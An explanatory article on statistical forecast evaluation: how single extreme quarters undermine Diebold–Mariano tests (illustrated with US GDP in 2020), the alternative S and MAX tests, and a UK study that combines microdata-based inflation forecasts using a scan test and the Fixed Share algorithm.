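A single extreme quarter can disable the Diebold–Mariano test, even when the better forecast also won that quarter. Suppose one of T loss differentials equals D and all the others are zero:

- The average is D/T.
- The standard deviation is D/√T, so the standard error of the average is D/T.

The extreme quarter increases the size of the average and its standard error by the same amount, so their ratio is 1, or −1 if D is negative, and never reaches 1.96 however large D is.

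Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2026) proved in *Comparing predictive ability in the presence of instability* that this also happens when the other quarters contain ordinary noise. If the extreme differential is large relative to √T, the ratio tends to 1 in absolute value, even if one forecast is better at every date. If it is small relative to √T, the test works as usual.

The table shows the effect for 80 quarters in which one forecast leads by 0.5 on average and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. One quarter has an additional differential of D, which can favour either forecast. The ratio is approximately (40 + D)/√(80 + D²).

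| Size of D | Ratio if D favours the better forecast | Ratio if D goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

When an episode lasts several quarters, the result depends on the bandwidth. With k equally extreme quarters in a row and no covariances in the long-run variance, the ratio tends to √k, which is 1.7 for three quarters and 2.8 for eight. With a bandwidth of 8, it is only about 1.1 for three quarters and 1.2 for eight. A researcher who ignores autocorrelation can therefore find seemingly significant evidence in a two-year inflation surge, even though the surge is a single event.

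### US GDP with and without 2020

Iacone and colleagues demonstrated the problem by comparing the Survey of Professional Forecasters' median forecast of current-quarter US nominal GDP growth with a forecast of zero growth. Nominal GDP normally rises with both output and prices, so zero is a poor forecast. They chose it because any reasonable test should reject equal accuracy.

| | 2000 to 2019 | 2000 to third quarter of 2020 |
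|---|---|---|
| Survey, typical error (points) | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Zero growth, typical error (points) | 1.29 | 1.94 |
| Survey error divided by zero-growth error | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Diebold–Mariano ratio | −5.76 | −1.75 |
| 5% critical value | 2.26 | 2.25 |

Adding three quarters improved the survey's relative accuracy but made its advantage statistically insignificant. The typical errors imply that those three quarters account for about 60% of the survey's total lead over all 83 quarters. The survey's lead in squared error averaged about 53 per quarter in those three, compared with 1.3 per quarter before them.

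The fluctuation test had the same difficulty when each window covered 30% of the test period. Its most extreme value shrank from −5.41 to −2.38, below the critical value of 3.01 in absolute value. With windows covering 10%, the test still rejected (−3.72 against 3.39), because three quarters make up a large part of an eight-quarter window. However, earlier simulations by Giacomini and Rossi found that the test rejects at the wrong rate with such short windows.

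In simulations that imitated these data, one forecast was better in every quarter and far better in the last three, yet the Diebold–Mariano test with a bandwidth of 8 rejected equal accuracy only 0.5% of the time. Smaller shocks also make the test less likely to detect the better forecast. When one forecast led by 0.65 per quarter, the test detected the lead 98% of the time. Adding 26 to its lead in a single quarter reduced the detection rate to 87%, and adding 26 in each of three quarters reduced it to 0.6%.

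### The S test and the MAX procedure

Iacone and colleagues propose two methods for detecting a brief change in relative accuracy. The S test, adapted from work by Donald Andrews, applies when the researcher knows the date of the episode. For a single suspect quarter, the steps are:

1. Average the loss differential over the whole test period, and square the suspect quarter's deviation from that average.
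2. For each other quarter, square its deviation from the average of the remaining ordinary quarters.
3. Reject the hypothesis that nothing unusual happened if the suspect quarter's figure is above the 95th percentile of the others.

The usual normal approximation cannot apply to an average of one observation, so the comparison with other quarters replaces it. This comparison requires the ordinary quarters to share the same distribution.

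To test several suspect quarters together, the researcher adds up their deviations and can weight them to allow for autocorrelation. The weights must come from the ordinary quarters alone. When Iacone and colleagues estimated them from the full GDP sample, the pandemic quarters inflated the estimated variance so much that the statistic was 0.21, below its critical value of 1.92. With weights from the years before 2020, the statistic was 3,060, above its critical value of 3.6.

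The MAX procedure applies when the date of the episode is unknown. The researcher finds the largest squared loss differential in an initial period assumed to be stable, and raises an alarm if a later one exceeds it. If nothing has changed, the largest value is equally likely to fall in any quarter. With 80 initial quarters and three monitored ones, the probability of a false alarm is therefore 3/83, or 3.6%. In the GDP data, the statistic was 96.8 for the pandemic quarters, far above the threshold of 6.0 from the earlier years.

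The same formula limits how long the MAX procedure can run. With 80 initial quarters, the chance of a false alarm passes 5% after about four monitored quarters and reaches 20% after 20. The S test also detects moderate changes more often than the MAX procedure, because it uses the date of the change. When one quarter's differential shifted by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, the S test detected the shift 32% of the time and the MAX procedure 19%.

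Both methods test whether relative accuracy was unusual in a few quarters, not which forecast is better. In the GDP data, the survey's lead grew in those quarters. When one forecast was better by the same amount in every quarter, both methods rejected only about 5% of the time. Larger shocks to inflation could also cause a rejection by making every loss differential more variable, even if neither forecast had gained an advantage.

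### Leaving extreme quarters out

Iacone and colleagues advise forecasters to exclude short periods of extreme instability from the comparison. Doing so corrects the result in the GDP data, and it suits a researcher who wants to know which forecast is better in ordinary quarters. But they also note that forecasters often care more about crises, because the risk of catastrophic errors is greater then.

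Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, agrees that pooling misleads but argues that researchers should show the extreme quarters openly. He compared forecasts of euro area GDP growth from the historical average, an autoregression, and a factor model, which extracts the shared movement of monthly indicators such as industrial output and exports. The table gives their mean squared errors.

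| Quarters | Historical average | Autoregression | Factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2019 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 2006 to third quarter of 2020 | 5.86 | 17.94 | 2.21 |
| Expansions only | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| Recessions only, including 2020 | 24.5 | 75.4 | 9.0 |

Over the full period, the factor model's error was 62% lower than that of the historical average, but it was 33% higher in expansions, which make up 45 of the 59 quarters. The autoregression went from slightly better than the average to three times worse, largely because of a single forecast. After GDP collapsed in the second quarter of 2020, it predicted a further fall of 17.8% in the third quarter, but GDP rose by 12.7%. This error accounts for about 88% of the autoregression's total squared error since 2006.

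This problem predates the pandemic. *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (2019) found that, for 1985–2011, most of the evidence favoring a complex model over an autoregression came from a few recession quarters, especially those of 2008–09.

Siliverstovs recommends plotting the running total of the loss differential, which jumps at each influential quarter. He also sorts the quarters from the smallest absolute differential to the largest and recalculates the ratio of mean squared errors as he adds each one, to show how many quarters the ranking depends on. He does this separately for expansions and recessions.

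Even when extreme quarters matter most, judging forecasts on those quarters alone can favor a biased forecast, just as someone who always predicts disaster will look good if others check the predictions only after disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, comparing the best possible forecast with one that was always 2.5 points higher. Over all outcomes, the best forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the biased one 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

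Excluding extreme outcomes creates the opposite bias. Suppose inflation is 2% in nine out of ten quarters and 7% in the rest, and nobody can tell in advance which quarters will be high. The constant forecast with the lowest mean squared error is 2.5%. If a researcher drops the quarters with 7% inflation, a forecast of 2% has the lowest error, even though it ignores the risk of a surge.

One way to avoid both biases is to group quarters by something known when the forecasts were made, such as the current inflation rate. Odendahl and colleagues do this with output growth. For forecasts that give probabilities, Lerch and colleagues recommend instead scoring every quarter but putting more weight on the probabilities of extreme outcomes. Suppose inflation exceeds 5% in one quarter out of 20, and one forecaster always gives this a probability of 5% while another always gives it 90%. The score is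 the squared gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if inflation exceeds 5% and 0 otherwise. Over all quarters, the average scores are 0.05 and 0.77, so the second forecaster is penalized for the false alarms. On the high-inflation quarters alone, the scores would be 0.90 and 0.01, and the second forecaster would look better. For single-number forecasts, Lerch and colleagues see no obvious remedy of this kind.

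The case for excluding the inflation surge is also weaker than the case for excluding 2020. Lockdowns caused a collapse and rebound within three quarters that ordinary models could not have predicted. The surge lasted long enough for forecasters to adapt, and users need to know how well they did.

### Forecasts from individual UK prices

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, a preliminary July 2026 study by Catherine Chen, Chen Gao, Jonathon Hazell, Lihua Lei and Chen Lian, keeps the inflation surge in the comparison and looks for methods that adapt to it. The study uses the records behind the UK consumer price index, about 90,000 prices a month from 1996 to 2024. For each of 11 spending categories, it calculates the share of prices that did not change, the average change among the rest, and nine points on the distribution of those changes. Including 12 months of each statistic gives 1,452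 predictors.

The first forecast used gradient-boosted trees to predict monthly inflation 1 to 24 months ahead. This method adds up many decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. A second forecast applied the same method to 36 economic and financial series. The benchmark was a seasonal model of past inflation, with the average of the last 12 months as another option. All three were refitted every month to the latest ten years of data, with settings chosen by accuracy over the previous 48 months.

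The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points of monthly inflation. Two columns show combinations of these forecasts.

| Months ahead and period | Past inflation | Individual prices | Economic series | All three combined | Combined without individual prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2015–2019 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 1, 2020–2024 | 0.392 | 0.358 | 0.361 | 0.344 | 0.349 |
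| 12, 2015–2019 | 0.156 | 0.176 | 0.188 | 0.156 | 0.160 |
| 12, 2020–2024 | 0.424 | 0.416 | 0.466 | 0.412 | 0.418 |
| 24, 2015–2019 | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.191 | 0.172 | 0.157 |
| 24, 2020–2024 | 0.581 | 0.427 | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.446 |

Averaged over the 24 horizons, the errors of the individual-price forecasts were about 25% larger than those of the past-inflation model in 2015–2019 and about 13% smaller in 2020–2024. Part of the gain at long horizons arises because the past-inflation model's error jumped from 0.47 at 20 months ahead to 0.65 at 21 months, while the error of the individual-price forecasts hardly changed.

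### Searching for a stretch where one forecast wins

The researchers developed a scan test to find periods in which one forecast beats another. The fluctuation test uses one window length and one horizon at a time, whereas the scan test covers every stretch of 6 to 12 months at all 24 horizons. That makes 34,776 combinations for the 215 months from January 2007 to November 2024. The null hypothesis is that the new forecast is no better than the benchmark in any month at any horizon. Rejecting it is therefore evidence that the new forecast is better at some time and horizon, whereas rejecting equal accuracy doesn't show which forecast is better. The test can also reject in both directions if each forecast is better at a different time.

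For each combination, the test computes:

score = (sum of the loss differentials) / (L^0.4 × Q^0.1)

L is the number of months, and Q is the sum of squared deviations of the differentials from their average. An ordinary ratio would divide by √Q instead, which is unreliable over such short periods. Six differentials between 0.09 and 0.11 can give a ratio of 30, while six between 0.5 and 1.5 give a ratio of 6, although the lead is ten times larger in the second case. The formula above gives scores of 0.6 and 2.9. The researchers chose the exponents using simulations based on their own data, in which larger exponents on Q led to too many false rejections.

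The test statistic is the highest score. To see how high it could be by chance, the researchers multiplied each month's deviations by a random number, using the same number for all horizons, and searched all the combinations again. They repeated this 4,999 times. Where the differentials were autocorrelated, they made the random numbers autocorrelated too. The table gives the p-values for this search and for a version that uses only the full 215-month period.

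| Comparison | Best stretch of 6–12 months | Whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Economic series against past inflation | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| Individual prices against past inflation | 0.041 | 0.152 |
| Individual prices against economic series | 0.258 | 0.026 |

The researchers added a forecast to the combination if at least one of two p-values was below 0.05 in its comparison with each forecast already included. Individual prices met this criterion, but accepting either p-value can raise the probability of a false rejection in each comparison from 5% to as much as 10%. Individual prices also did not forecast significantly better than past inflation over the whole period.

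### Moving weight to the recent winner

The combination uses Fixed Share, an algorithm that Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998. It keeps a separate set of weights for each horizon, starting with a third on each forecast. When a new inflation figure arrives, the forecaster updates the weights:

1. Take 2% of every weight and share it equally among the three forecasts.
2. Multiply each weight by exp(−0.5 × the forecast's absolute error).
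3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the forecasts based on past inflation, individual prices and economic series have weights of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and errors of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 points. Their new weights are 0.76, 0.13 and 0.12. The weights change little after one bad month but a lot after several in a row. The sharing step keeps any forecast's weight from falling so close to zero that it could not recover when conditions change.

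The error of a 12-month-ahead forecast is not known until a year after the forecast is made, so the algorithm applies the sharing step once for each month of the horizon. In the example, this brings the weights to 0.66, 0.17 and 0.16. At 24 months ahead, no forecast can have a weight above 0.74 or below 0.13.

In 2015–2019 the combination's error differed from the past-inflation model's by 1.2% on average and was never more than 9% higher. In 2020–2024 the combination's error was lower at all 24 horizons, by 16% on average. A single model with all the predictors did worse than the combination by about 20 percentage points in the earlier period and 4 in the later one, which suggests that it overfitted.

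Individual prices account for only a small part of the gain. The same algorithm without them was nearly as good after 2020, and adding them reduced the error by 2.9% on average. The average weight on individual prices rose from 0.21 to 0.41 for forecasts six months ahead, but only from 0.32 to 0.36 for forecasts 12 months ahead. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from averaging different forecasts rather than switching between them.

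Even if inflation is not stationary, a mathematical guarantee limits how far Fixed Share's total error can exceed that of the best sequence of forecasts chosen in hindsight. One term of this limit is proportional to the learning rate (0.5 here) times the number of months times the horizon. At 24 months ahead this product is 2,580, while the total error of any of the forecasts over the 215 months is probably below 130. The guarantee is therefore of little use in a sample of this size, and the evidence for the algorithm is its forecasting record.

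### How much one episode can prove

The strongest statistical result in the UK study is that adding individual prices to the combination significantly improved forecasts in 2020–2024 (p = 0.001), averaged over all horizons, but not in 2015–2019 (p = 0.548). The first p-value means that the gain was larger than month-to-month noise in those years would explain. It does not measure how much the gain would vary from one inflation surge to the next, because the data contain only one rise and fall of this size. The period fits only two non-overlapping 24-month-ahead forecasts.

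Economic theory offers some independent support. In models where firms pay a cost to change prices, overall economic data contain nearly everything a forecaster needs after small shocks, but the distribution of individual price changes adds information after large ones. The study's results match this pattern. But in these models a large shock also makes more firms change their prices, and the share of unchanged prices contributed nothing to the gain after 2020. The largest part of that 2.9% gain, 1.0 points, came from indicators for the month of the year.

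The researchers also made their larger decisions, such as which price statistics to use, after the surge, although they chose the models' settings using only data available at each date. They used data up to November 2024 to decide which forecasts to combine, then evaluated the combination from 2007. A forecaster in 2019 would have had little reason to include individual prices, because forecasts using them had done worse at every horizon over the previous five years. The version the researchers preferred was also the best after 2020. Leaving out sale prices would have made the forecast from individual prices 2.3 points better before 2020 and 8.9 points worse afterwards.

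Separate results for 2008 and 2011, when UK inflation also went above 5%, would show whether individual prices improved forecasts in smaller surges. The data since December 2024, which include the energy shock of 2026, offer a better test because they were not used in the study's estimates. Running the published method on them unchanged would show whether the weight moves to individual prices again, and whether it does so early enough to improve the forecasts.
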